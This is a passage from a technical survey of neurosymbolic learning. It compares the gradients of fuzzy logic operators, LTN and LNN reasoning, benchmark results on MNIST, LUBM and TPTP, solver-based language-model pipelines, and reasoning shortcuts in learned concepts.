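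This lets NeuPSL reason about many examples at once. Pryor and colleagues tested it on digit addition with only 40, 60 or 80 different images, some of which appeared in several sums. If an image appears in one sum that equals 10 and another that equals 2, it must show a 1 or a 2, whereas the first sum alone would allow any digit from 1 to 9. NeuPSL and DeepProbLog improved as the number of sums per image rose, and NeuPSL was the most accurate throughout. LTN and the plain network gained least. Pryor and colleagues attribute this to the two methods handling each batch of sums independently.

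They also classified scientific papers by topic, using the soft rule that a paper tends to share the topic of the papers it cites. DeepProbLog timed out. On the Cora dataset, the better of two NeuPSL models reached 81.2% in 4 seconds of inference, while DeepStochLog, a more scalable relative of DeepProbLog, reached 70.0% in 165 seconds. A graph neural network without explicit rules reached 79.5% in 1.3 seconds.

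## Which fuzzy operators train well, and which logical laws they give up

A fuzzy system evaluates a rule at a single set of truth degrees, so its gradients depend on the functions that represent "and", "or", "if ... then" and the quantifiers. Logicians chose most of these functions for the algebraic laws they satisfy. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many of them, including some of the best known, are unsuitable for training.

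In the chair example, the network outputs 0.9 for chair(o1), 0.95 for partOf(o2, o1), 0.5 for cushion(o2) and 0.1 for armRest(o2). The product operators gave all four outputs different derivatives, with the largest for the cushion. The Gödel operators give a different result:

- antecedent: min(0.9, 0.95) = 0.9
- consequent: max(0.5, 0.1) = 0.5
- whole rule: max(1 − 0.9, 0.5) = 0.5

Only the cushion output affects this value, so the derivative with respect to it is 1 and the other three derivatives are 0. This correction is sensible here but fragile, because the whole gradient would switch to chair(o1) if the outputs for cushion and armrest were both just below 0.1.

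The Łukasiewicz operators treat all four outputs alike:

- antecedent: 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85
- consequent: 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6
- whole rule: 1 − 0.85 + 0.6 = 0.75

The derivative is 1 for cushion and armrest and −1 for chair and partOf. If training moves each output by 0.0625, the antecedent and the consequent are both 0.725 and the rule is completely true. The gradient then becomes zero, although the cushion output is still only 0.56 and the armrest output has risen by the same amount.

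### Inputs that receive no gradient

Van Krieken and colleagues look for two defects in fuzzy operators. The first is a vanishing derivative, which is zero over a whole range of inputs and so gives training no signal there. The second is being single-passing, which means that at most one of the operator's inputs has a nonzero derivative at any time. The Gödel operators are single-passing, and so is every formula built from them. For a batch of 64 objects, a Gödel version of the chair rule would evaluate 4,096 instantiations but correct only one output in one of them. That instantiation may well be a genuine exception, such as a raven covered in red paint when the rule is "all ravens are black".

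Training with Gödel operators can also get stuck. An example is "(a or b) and (not a or c)" with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first bracket has the lower truth value, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second bracket has the lower value, and training reduces a again. The values of b and c never change, although raising either would allow training to satisfy both brackets.

On the formula "(a and b) or (not a and c)", training with the Gödel operators always reaches a solution, while training with the Łukasiewicz operators reaches one from about 83.5% of random starting points. At about a sixth of starting points, both Łukasiewicz "and"s are exactly 0 and stay 0 when the inputs change slightly.

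This second problem gets much worse with more instances. A Łukasiewicz "for all" over n instances has a nonzero gradient only if their average truth degree exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten instances and 0.9998 for 4,096. Only 1/n! of the possible combinations of truth degrees meet this condition, or about one in 3.6 million for ten instances.

The Yager family connects the Gödel and Łukasiewicz operators. Its "and" is

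max(0, 1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p))

With p = 1 this Yager operator is the Łukasiewicz "and", and as p grows it approaches the minimum. Extending the formula to n inputs, removing the cutoff at 0 and rescaling the result gives the generalised mean of the errors, which LTN uses for "for all". This aggregator has no flat region, but it no longer equals a chain of "and"s.

The product "and" has a weaker form of the problem. The derivative of a × b with respect to a is b, so if both are 0.1, both derivatives are only 0.1, even though the statement is far from true. A product of thousands of truth degrees can also be too small for a computer to represent. For an outermost "for all", taking the logarithm solves both problems. The log of the product is a sum of logs, and its derivative with respect to a truth degree x is 1/x, whatever the other values are. This log-product aggregator works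 the same way as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

### Satisfying a rule by denying its condition

Suppose a network describes an object as a raven that isn't black, and the rule is "all ravens are black". Training can raise "black", lower "raven", do both, or leave the object as an exception. Non-black things that aren't ravens vastly outnumber ravens, so lowering "raven" is usually the right correction. The implications differ in how they divide the gradient between the antecedent a and the consequent c:

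| Implication | Derivative for c | Derivative for a |
|---|---|---|
| Product, S-implication | a | −(1 − c) |
| Product, R-implication, if a > c | 1/a | −c/a² |
| Gödel, S-implication | 1 if c > 1 − a, otherwise 0 | −1 if c < 1 − a, otherwise 0 |
| Gödel, R-implication, if a > c | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz, if a > c | 1 | −1 |

The three implications marked "if a > c" have no gradient when a is lower than c. Outputs of 0.499 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" are clearly uncertain, but the rule provides no gradient to change them. If the outputs are 0.1 and 0, the product R-implication has a derivative of 10 with respect to "black", even though such low outputs mean that the object is probably neither black nor a raven. Training with the Gödel R-implication can never lower the antecedent.

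The product S-implication has more sensible derivatives. It raises the consequent in proportion to the antecedent, and lowers the antecedent in proportion to how false the consequent is. But the derivative that lowers the antecedent doesn't depend on the antecedent's own truth value. When both outputs are close to 0, the rule is already almost completely true, yet the derivative for "raven" is still close to −1. Most objects are of this kind, so most of the gradient lowers the "raven" output, and a network that never recognises a raven satisfies the rule perfectly.

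The two corrections can also combine badly. If "raven" starts at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5, following the gradient to a maximum lowers "raven" to about 0.3 and raises "black" to 1. The value of "black" rose because the object was probably a raven, but the object is now rated as probably not a raven.

The problem can't be detected from the satisfaction level. If a network classifies one object as a white raven, it gets the same score whether it classifies a thousand other objects as black ravens or as neither black nor ravens. Van Krieken and colleagues relate this to Hempel's raven paradox, in which observing something that is neither black nor a raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black.

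The aggregator can reduce the imbalance. With LTN's "for all" and p = 2, the derivative for each instance has that instance's error, a(1 − c), as a factor. This error is 0 when a and c are both 0, so the unnecessary pressure on the antecedent disappears, whereas it remains with the log-product aggregator.

Van Krieken and colleagues also propose sigmoidal implications, which pass the value I of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve:

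((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − 1/2)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

σ is the sigmoid function and s sets the steepness. The other terms stretch the curve so that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. With s = 9, the slope is 2.3 at I = 0.5 but only 0.1 at I = 1, so the derivative with respect to the antecedent at a = c = 0 shrinks from −1 to −0.1. More of the gradient goes to instances the network is uncertain about. The slope is also 0.1 at I = 0, but the log-product aggregator compensates by dividing the gradient by the truth degree.

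### Testing the operators on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images. The network learned to classify digits and to judge whether a relation held between two images. In one task the relation was "same digit", with rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". In the other it was "the digits add up to 9", with one rule that every image has a partner satisfying this relation and another that lists the ten possible pairs of digits. The loss combined the rules, applied to unlabelled images, with ordinary losses for the labelled digits and relations.

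The table gives the percentage of test digits that the network classified correctly when all the operators came from one family. Without rules, the network reached 95.2%.

| Family | Same digit, S-implication | Same digit, R-implication | Sum of 9, S-implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.3 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 77.7 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| Yager, p = 20 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
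| Product | 96.5 | 94.8 | 96.1 |

Only the product family with its S-implication did clearly better than training without rules. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rules had a weight of 10 in the product runs and 1 in the others, and the product family used the log-product aggregator. For the Łukasiewicz operators and Yager with p = 2, the gradient of the rules was zero throughout the runs on sums of 9.

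The experiment also measured how much of the gradient went in the right direction. With ten equally common digits, the antecedent "x and y are both zeros" is false for 99% of pairs, so lowering antecedents at random is right 99% of the time. The consequent "x and y are the same digit" is true for 10% of pairs, so raising consequents at random is right 10% of the time. With the product S-implication, 92% of the gradient went to antecedents. Of the remaining 8%, which went to consequents, 72% went to ones that were true. With the product R-implication, 62% of the gradient went to consequents, and 4% of that was correct.

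However, removing the antecedent's gradient does not solve the problem. In training, the Łukasiewicz implication and the Gödel R-implication differ only in that the Gödel R-implication never changes the antecedent. With the other operators held fixed, Łukasiewicz reached 96.0% and Gödel 90.5%. Corrections to the antecedent let a network satisfy a rule by denying its condition, but they were also the most reliable corrections, at least on tasks where the condition is rarely true.

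Mixing operators from different families gave the highest accuracy. The basic mixture used the log-product for "for all", a generalised mean with p = 1.5 for "there exists", Yager operators with p = 1.5 for "and" and "or", and the sigmoidal version of the product implication. It reached 97.0% on sums of 9, or 97.7% with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Using the rules from both tasks raised this to 98.0%. Replacing the log-product with the minimum reduced accuracy on the same-digit task from 96.3% to 86.6%.

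Operators are hard to rank one at a time. The product "and" and "or" belonged to the best single family, but in this mixture they lowered accuracy on sums of 9 to 20.3%. The sigmoidal implication matched the ordinary product implication under Adam, at 96.3%, but did better than it under plain gradient descent.

Mixed operators no longer give equivalent formulas the same truth degree. If A and B are both 0.5, "if A then B" is 0.91 in the basic mixture, while "not A or B" is 0.79. The accuracy is also lower than that of specialised methods for learning from few labels, such as Ladder Networks, which had reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

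### How LTN avoids the extreme cases

LTN also mixes families, with product connectives and generalised means for the quantifiers. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues list the inputs at which this combination still fails:

| Operator | Inputs | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | Both 0 | No gradient |
| a or b | Both 1 | No gradient |
| if a then c | a = 0, c = 1 | No gradient |
| there exists | All close to 0 | Exploding gradient |
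| for all | All close to 1 | Exploding gradient |

In the last case with p = 2, the derivative contains a factor of 1 divided by the square root of the summed squared errors. This factor grows without limit as the errors approach zero.

The remedy is to move truth degrees slightly away from 0 or 1 before applying the operators:

- π₀(a) = (1 − ε)a + ε, which is never 0
- π₁(a) = (1 − ε)a, which is never 1

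"And", "there exists" and the antecedent of an implication use π₀, while "or", "for all" and the consequent use π₁. With ε = 0.01, the "and" of two completely false statements has a derivative of about 0.01 with respect to each, instead of 0. This prevents numerical failures, but the gradient is still smallest when both statements are completely false and most need correcting.

These stable product operators violate one of the defining laws of a t-norm, which says that combining a statement with a completely true one leaves its truth degree unchanged. With ε = 0.01, combining 0.5 with 1 gives 0.505 instead of 0.5. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues found the modified operators important for numerical stability in their experiments.

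LTN addresses the single-passing problem by starting training with a low p, which gives every candidate for "there exists" a gradient, and then raising p as training continues.

### Moving the whole calculation to logarithms

The log-product aggregator works only if "for all" is the outermost part of a formula. Its values lie between minus infinity and 0, so a fuzzy "or" can't take them as inputs. A formula such as "everyone smokes or everyone exercises" therefore has no value. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger (2023), in *logLTN*, solve this by evaluating the entire formula in logarithms:

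- "and" adds the logs of the truth degrees
- "for all" averages them
- "or" and "there exists" use (1/α) × log(average of e^(αx)), where x stands for each log

The simplest "or" is the maximum, but it is single-passing. A common smooth substitute, LogSumExp, can exceed the maximum and so produce truth degrees above 1. Averaging instead of summing prevents this. Converted back from logarithms, the averaged formula is the generalised mean that LTN uses for "there exists", with α in place of p. It doesn't match classical "or" exactly. At α = 6, "A or B" has a truth degree of 0.89 instead of 1 when A is completely true and B is completely false.

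"For all" uses an average because a sum would give more weight to rules with more instances. With a sum over 800 instances, a "for all" rule would have 800 times the total gradient of a "there exists" rule. In ordinary truth degrees, averaging instead of summing replaces a product with a geometric mean.

Negation needs special treatment because rounding can turn log(1 − output) into minus infinity. For example, when the input to a sigmoid is 20, its output rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger avoid this by using the identity log(1 − σ(x)) = log σ(x) − x, which gives about −20 for this input, and derive a similar identity for softmax.

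These identities cover only the negation of basic statements, so logLTN first has to rewrite formulas such as "not (A and B)" as "not A or not B". The two are no longer equivalent. If A and B are both 0.5, the first formula is 0.75, using the product for "and", while the second is 0.5, using the maximum for "or". Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger prove that with these two operators the rewritten formula is never truer than the original, so it is safe to train on.

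That guarantee no longer fully holds after the switch to averages. Suppose P has truth degrees of 0 and 0.5 for two objects. At α = 6, "there is no P" has a truth degree of 0.55, but the rewritten version, "everything is not P", has 0.71.

In tests on adding two-digit numbers and grouping 801 tumour samples by gene activity, logLTN outperformed earlier combinations of operators. Each modification was essential to this result.

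### Why no "and" keeps every law

A better-designed operator can't avoid all of these losses. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied the problem in robot control using signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses rules about how a system behaves over time. The reward for learning is a score that is positive if the robot satisfies a rule and negative if it doesn't. If "and" is computed as the minimum of the scores, progress on one task doesn't raise the reward while another task has an equal or lower score. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this shadowing.

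They show that three desirable properties of "and" are incompatible:

- Idempotence: "A and A" has the same value as A.
- Associativity: the grouping of three or more inputs doesn't matter.
- Shadow-lifting: if all the inputs are equal and not zero, raising any one of them raises the result.

The simplest case is an "and" whose value rises whenever any input rises. Such an operator cannot be both idempotent and associative. If it were, the list 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 would have the same value as 0.5, 0.6, because the two copies of 0.5 would merge. The list 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 would reduce to the same pair. The two longer lists would then have equal values, but the second should have a higher value because its middle input is higher.

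Shadow-lifting concerns only equal inputs, but the same conclusion holds for a differentiable "and". Suppose raising one of two equal inputs by a small amount δ raises the result by gδ. Associativity and idempotence together require g = g², and shadow-lifting requires g to be positive, so g is 1 for each input. But idempotence also requires the two values of g to add up to 1, not 2.

Each of the common choices gives up a different property:

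| Operation | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Shadow-lifting |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Idempotence |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | Associativity |

LTN gives up idempotence in its connectives and associativity in its quantifiers. If three rules have satisfaction levels of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.7, but averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.6. The Łukasiewicz "and", the basis of LNN's standard neurons, is associative but not idempotent.

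Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that an "and" can't be idempotent, smooth everywhere and always have the correct sign. If one score is 0 and the other is positive, the result must be 0, because its sign has to change when the first score changes sign. The derivative with respect to each score is therefore 0 when both scores are 0. But idempotence requires the result to rise at the same rate as the scores when they increase together from 0.

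Their own "and" is not associative. For positive scores, it is a weighted average in which lower scores count more, and a parameter ν sets how much more. As ν grows, the result approaches the minimum score. For scores of 1 and 2, it is 1.27 at ν = 1 and 1.01 at ν = 5.

### A machine-checked comparison

The logics in this literature use different scales and notations, which makes their properties hard to compare. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) defines them in a single language within Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The type of a formula records which connectives its logic defines, so Rocq rejects a formula that uses "not" in a logic without negation.

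The comparison includes DL2, a logic for training networks, whose basic statements compare numbers. A true comparison scores 0, and a false one scores minus the size of the violation. The score of an "and" statement is the sum of its parts' scores. The table also covers algebra and proof theory. A residuated lattice is the standard algebraic structure behind fuzzy logics, and a sound sequent calculus is a set of proof rules that never leads to a false conclusion.

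| Logic | Residuated lattice | Idempotent "and" | Shadow-lifting | Sound sequent calculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yager | Yes | No | No | Unknown |
| Product | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DL2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL, finite ν | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |

Affeldt and colleagues conclude that product logic and DL2 are the most promising for combining algebra, proof theory and training. Their formal proofs also showed that the original proof of shadow-lifting for STL was incomplete and that the group's own earlier paper had scaled some comparisons incorrectly.

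But their product logic differs from the version that trained well on MNIST. A residuated lattice requires "a and b" to be no truer than c exactly when b is no truer than "if a then c", so the implication must be the R-implication. In the MNIST experiments, the product R-implication did worse than training without rules. Negation changes too. "Not a" is 1 if a is 0 and 0 otherwise, so it gives no gradient for any positive a. Affeldt and colleagues check shadow-lifting only for "and", so the check doesn't reveal either problem.

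Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) propose a new logic to overcome the trade-off in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. They cite an experimental comparison in which a lower loss did not reliably lead to good verification results with any of the most popular differentiable logics.

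## Can these systems draw conclusions as well as fit rules?

Training a Logic Tensor Network (LTN) makes its rules as true as possible under one network, but a statement follows from the rules only if it is true in every case where they are true. If the only rule is "A or B", a network that makes both A and B true satisfies it completely. But A doesn't follow from the rule, because B could be true on its own.

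LTN and LNN differ most clearly in how they draw conclusions. LNN calculates truth bounds from its formulas, so making a prediction and drawing a conclusion are the same operation. LTN only evaluates formulas under the network it has trained, and requires a separate search to determine whether one formula follows from others.

### Consequence with a threshold

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues distinguish querying from reasoning. Querying means computing the truth degree of a formula under the trained network. This takes a single forward calculation and also works for objects that weren't in the training data. Reasoning means determining whether a formula φ is a logical consequence of the knowledge base K. In fuzzy logic, φ is a consequence of K if it has a truth degree of 1 under every interpretation that gives every formula in K a truth degree of 1.

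LTN rarely reaches a satisfaction level of exactly 1, so the definition needs a threshold q, greater than 0.5 and less than 1:

φ follows from K if, for every setting of the parameters, satisfaction(K) ≥ q implies truth degree(φ) ≥ q

A query checks one setting of the parameters, whereas this definition covers all of them.

With this threshold, an axiom can fail to follow from a knowledge base that contains it, because the satisfaction level of K is a kind of average over its axioms. Suppose K contains two axioms, A and B, with truth degrees of 0.93 and 1. With LTN's usual exponent p = 2, the satisfaction level is 0.9505, so at q = 0.95 K counts as true but A does not. With 100 axioms, one could have a truth degree of only 0.5 and K would still count as true if the other 99 were fully true. Combining the axioms with the minimum would solve this problem, but then only the least satisfied axiom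 would receive a gradient.

Contradictory axioms keep the satisfaction level below 1, so if the threshold q is high enough, no setting of the parameters reaches it. Every formula and its negation then follow. Everything also follows from a contradiction in classical logic, but in LTN this depends on the user's choice of q.

### Ten runs with the same wrong answer

A network usually has infinitely many possible settings, so LTN can't check them all. One shortcut is to train the network several times and query φ after each run. If φ reaches the threshold every time, the user concludes that it follows from the knowledge base.

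Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues use the "A or B" example to show how this can fail. The only trainable parameters are the truth degrees of A and B, with no neural network. With the product operator, the satisfaction level is A + B − AB, and the threshold is 0.95. The derivative is 1 − B with respect to A and 1 − A with respect to B. Both truth degrees start at 0, so their derivatives are equal, and training raises them together until both reach 1. This happens in all ten runs, so the method wrongly concludes that A follows from "A or B".

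Ten runs from the same starting point are not ten independent tests. If A had started at 0 and B at 0.5, small gradient steps would have kept the difference between (1 − A)² and (1 − B)² constant. Training would have stopped at about A = 0.13 and B = 1, a counterexample. Varying the starting point would therefore help here, but the paper warns that even many starting points may lead to solutions that don't represent all the others.

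The example of the fourteen people also shows that a formula can have a high truth degree without following from the rules. Under the rules, all smokers have cancer, but not everyone with cancer has to smoke. Person k doesn't smoke but could have cancer, since k's health is unknown and no axiom rules it out. "Everyone with cancer smokes" is therefore not a deduction from the rules, yet its truth value moved towards true during training. This is a reasonable generalisation, since the only two people known to have cancer both smoke.

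### Searching for a counterexample

The alternative that Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prefer is refutation, which looks directly for parameters that satisfy the knowledge base and make φ false. In principle, the search minimises

truth degree(φ) + penalty

where the penalty is a constant greater than 1 if satisfaction(K) is below q, and 0 otherwise. Lowering φ can never gain more than 1, so it never pays to violate the knowledge base. But this penalty changes in a jump and so gives no gradient. LTN therefore uses a smoother penalty, where K now stands for the satisfaction level:

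- if K ≤ q: β(q − K)
- if K > q: α(e^(q − K) − 1)

In the example, β is 10 and α is 0.05. The high β heavily penalises falling short of the threshold, while the small α leaves a slight gradient above it. The table compares the two objectives at three points. Ordinary training maximises the satisfaction level, and refutation minimises the value in the last column.

| A | B | Satisfaction of "A or B" | Refutation objective |
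|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.002 |

Ordinary training doesn't favor the third point over the second, but refutation does. At the start, the derivatives of the refutation objective are −9 for A and −10 for B, so the search raises both. Once the satisfaction level passes 0.95, almost all the remaining gradient lowers A, while B rises to keep the rule satisfied. The search ends at A = 0 and B = 1, which shows that A doesn't follow.

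Anyone can check a counterexample by evaluating the two formulas at the parameters found. A failed search leaves nothing comparable to check, and the paper says only that the consequence is then "assumed" to hold. The original objective would settle the question if the search were certain to find its lowest possible value, but gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. The risk is greater when the predicates are neural networks with many parameters.

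The search can also end with the knowledge base below the threshold. This may mean no parameters satisfy the knowledge base, in which case every formula follows from it, or that the search didn't find them. Even a perfect search would cover only networks of the chosen architecture and the objects on the user's list.

LNN answers the same question without a search. If "A or B" is completely true and nothing is known about A or B, the downward pass gives A a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0, so A keeps the bounds [0, 1] and correctly remains unknown. Whereas LTN can accept an invalid conclusion, LNN can miss a valid one. For example, its passes fail to derive C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", although C follows.

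### Smokers and friends

Riegel and colleagues compared the two systems on part of the smokers example, using the eight people a to h and the five rules from the 2016 LTN experiment. They set LTN's published satisfaction levels beside the bounds LNN learned. The LNN figures below come from a run that trained the bounds of the facts and rules but not the weights.

| Rule | LTN satisfaction level | LNN truth bounds |
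|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a friend | 100% | 100% |
| Nobody is their own friend | 98% | 83–98% |
| Friendship is mutual | 90% | 97–100% |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 96% | 65–100% |
| Smokers have cancer | 77% | 58–100% |

The disagreement is mainly about the fourth rule. Two smokers, a and g, have friends, b and h, who don't smoke. Riegel and colleagues object that LTN gives the rule 96% despite this evidence, whereas LNN relaxed it to between 65% and 100% and removed every contradiction from the network. They also report that LNN inferred the missing half of each friendship, which LTN did not fully do.

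The facts and rules in this data can't all hold, so any system that keeps them has to compromise. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, by contrast, see this as the reason for using a fuzzy logic. Their 2022 version of LTN compromised by only partly satisfying the rule about friends of smokers. The 96% comes from the 2016 version, which used different operators and networks.

The two percentages also measure different things. Eight people form 64 ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves, and the rule fails for only two of them. An ordinary average would therefore be 97%, even with all the facts as given. The 2016 version of LTN used a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values, so the match with 96% is only approximate. LTN's figure is a reasonable measure of how commonly the rule holds. LNN uses the minimum for "for all", so its bounds depend on the exceptions.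 A user needs LTN's figure to judge whether the rule is a good generalisation, and LNN's to decide whether to apply it to one particular person.

LNN's consistency also has a price. At the start, a smokes, a and b are friends, and the rule is completely true, so b must smoke. But b is recorded as a non-smoker, which makes the contradiction as large as it can be. Training spread the correction over all four statements:

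| Statement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| a smokes | 100% | 63–100% |
| a and b are friends | 100% | 66–100% |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 100% | 65–100% |
| b smokes | 0% | 0–40% |

The three lower bounds now give b a lower bound of 0.63 + 0.66 + 0.65 − 2, which is below zero. The smoking rule therefore no longer leads to any conclusion about b, and the contradiction is gone. The rule that friendship is mutual is still useful, since it gives "b is a friend of a" a lower bound of 0.66 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.63. But LNN has also weakened the recorded facts that a smokes and that a and b are friends, although the problem may lie entirely in the smoking rule. LTN's training changes given facts too. A user who trusts the records can fix their bounds in LNN, but Riegel and colleagues didn't do so here.

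They repeated the test with three more rules, which a Markov logic network had learned from the same data. Such a network gives each rule a weight, and worlds that violate rules with high weights are less probable. Two of the new rules had high weights but caused 117 of the 121 contradictions in the LNN. Training again removed all the contradictions, but it also weakened rules that hadn't caused any. When the weights were also trainable, the lower bound for mutual friendship fell to 51%.

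### An ontology and a library of theorems

The smokers example is tiny and contradictory. To test deduction on consistent knowledge, Riegel and colleagues used the Lehigh University Benchmark (LUBM), an artificial dataset about a university. It comes with an ontology, a formal description of categories such as "person" and "university" and of the relations between them. The version they used had 102,707 facts and 14 queries, which range from simple lookups to questions that require several steps of reasoning.

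The network had 257 nodes, each with a table of the objects it applied to. After a few upward and downward passes, the bounds stopped changing. Riegel and colleagues then attached a small network for each query and read the answers in one upward pass. They compared LNN with three existing systems for storing and querying such data. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the system returns.

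| System | Precision | Recall | Answers to query 6 | Answers to query 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNN | 100% | 100% | 7,790 | 208 |
| Stardog | 100% | 100% | 7,790 | 208 |
| Blazegraph | 100% | 78% | 5,916 | 103 |
| Virtuoso | 100% | 72% | 5,916 | 103 |

(The averages for Blazegraph and Virtuoso appear to treat query 2, which has no correct answers, differently. If an empty answer counted as correct for both, Virtuoso's recall would be 79%.)

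The result shows that LNN's inference works on a knowledge base with many facts, which the small examples could not show. It doesn't show an advantage over symbolic reasoning, since Stardog answered every query correctly without a neural network. The 14 queries also don't prove that LNN finds every valid conclusion. They would reveal the gap in its passes only if one of them required reasoning by cases, as in the example with A, B and C.

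LNN may have an advantage when its knowledge contains errors. According to Riegel and colleagues, symbolic reasoners typically report an inconsistency, which someone must then correct. To test LNN, they changed the rule for the relation "has a degree from" so that degrees came from a person instead of a university. They also added the correct rule that nothing is both a person and a university. The bounds became contradictory at the node for the false rule. After that node was given a low weight, LNN again answered all 14 queries with full precision and recall. The test included only one false rule, and Riegel and colleagues acknowledge that finding the conflict didn't require deep reasoning.

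The theorem-proving test is much narrower. It uses problems from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a standard library of more than 22,000 problems. Riegel and colleagues began with 937 first-order problems about common-sense reasoning and removed every one that used functions or equality, which the 2020 version of LNN couldn't handle. That left only 25 problems, and LNN proved all of them within seconds.

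These 25 problems are less than 3% of the original 937, and the selection excluded the features that LNN lacked. In the whole library, 77% of the problems use equality. Riegel and colleagues also give all 25 a difficulty level of 1, which they read from the file names, on a scale that reaches 100 in this part of the library. Because the sample wasn't random, the result can't be used to estimate how often LNN would succeed on other problems. Even in a random sample, 25 successes in 25 attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. Riegel and colleagues did not run a conventional theorem prover on the same problems. They compared LNN with earlier neural provers, none of which, they note, had succeeded at classical theorem proving. The test shows that LNN can carry out some formal proofs, but it provides no evidence that LNN can compete with specialised provers.

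### Language models joined to solvers

LTN and LNN both need a user to write the rules for each new subject. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning*, Chen (2025) sees this as a major obstacle to general reasoning. Chen favours a design in which a language model writes the premises and a separate program draws the conclusion.

Chen's system answers a question such as "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" in three stages:

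1. A language model writes down relevant facts and "if ... then" statements in English.
2. Another language model translates them into a logic program. A filter blocks any output that would break the program's grammar.
3. Clingo, a symbolic solver, derives the answer.

The solver in the last stage always draws correct conclusions from the program it receives, so errors must come from the premises or the translation. For example, if one premise contains "1519" and another contains "16th century", the solver can't compare the two dates.

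Chen tested this system on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on many subjects:

| Method | Language model for the premises | Correct answers | Questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in English, no solver | Llama2-7B | 60.6% | 0.6% |
| Solver with grammar filter | Llama2-7B | 54.5% | 1.5% |
| Solver without grammar filter | Llama2-7B | 48.5% | 17.8% |

The filter clearly helped, but the complete system was less accurate than the language model without a solver, and its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen still prefers the solver because its reasoning is easier to follow and the system keeps the language model's general knowledge.

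The study tested neither LTN nor IBM's LNN, so it provides little evidence about them. Chen left them out because they require the logical structure to be specified in advance. The study's "Logic Neural Network" is one of the unrelated logic-gate networks that share the abbreviation LNN. Its scores can't be compared with the solver's because the two ran on different benchmarks. The gate network classified census records with 84.8% accuracy and breast-cancer records with 78.6%, while the solver was tested on StrategyQA.

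Chen's arguments apply only partly to these systems. The objection that nobody can follow a line of reasoning through 640 gates applies less to IBM's LNN, because a user wrote the formulas that its neurons represent, though a large set of weighted formulas would also be hard to follow. The objection that building logic into a network means giving up the abilities of a language model doesn't apply to LTN in principle, since a predicate can be any differentiable network, including one that has already learned from text. The objection that rules must be written by hand applies to both systems.

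Llama2-7B is also far weaker than current models. By late 2026, AI systems could solve major open problems with proofs that a computer can check. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

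## Do the learned concepts mean what the rules say?

A correct deduction is only as reliable as the facts it starts from. In LTN and DeepProbLog, those facts often come from a neural network that was trained without labels for them, as when a network learns to recognize digits when only their sums are labeled.

Suppose every training pair shows a 1 beside a 2, with the label 3. The network has to output two digits that add up to 3, and there are four ways to do so:

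| Output for the 1 | Output for the 2 | Sum (correct: 3) | Sum of a 1 and another 1 (correct: 2) | Product (correct: 2) | First digit larger? (correct: no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Only the first row is intended, but all four satisfy the rule for addition and have the same loss. Training can reach any of them, depending on the starting values of the parameters, and more pictures of the same pair wouldn't rule out the other three. The errors appear only with a new combination of digits or a new rule. For example, a network that swaps the two digits still gets their product right but gives the wrong answer about which is larger.

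The last three rows are reasoning shortcuts. The network satisfies the rules and predicts the labels, but its concepts (here, the digits) don't have their intended meaning.

The same thing can happen in driving. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian makes the car stop at all the right times. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, imagine reusing this network in an ambulance that is allowed to run red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would then not stop for pedestrians.

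### Shortcuts as optimal solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a set of concept predictions that achieves the lowest possible training loss but differs from the true concepts. Longer training can't remove it because the loss is already at its minimum.

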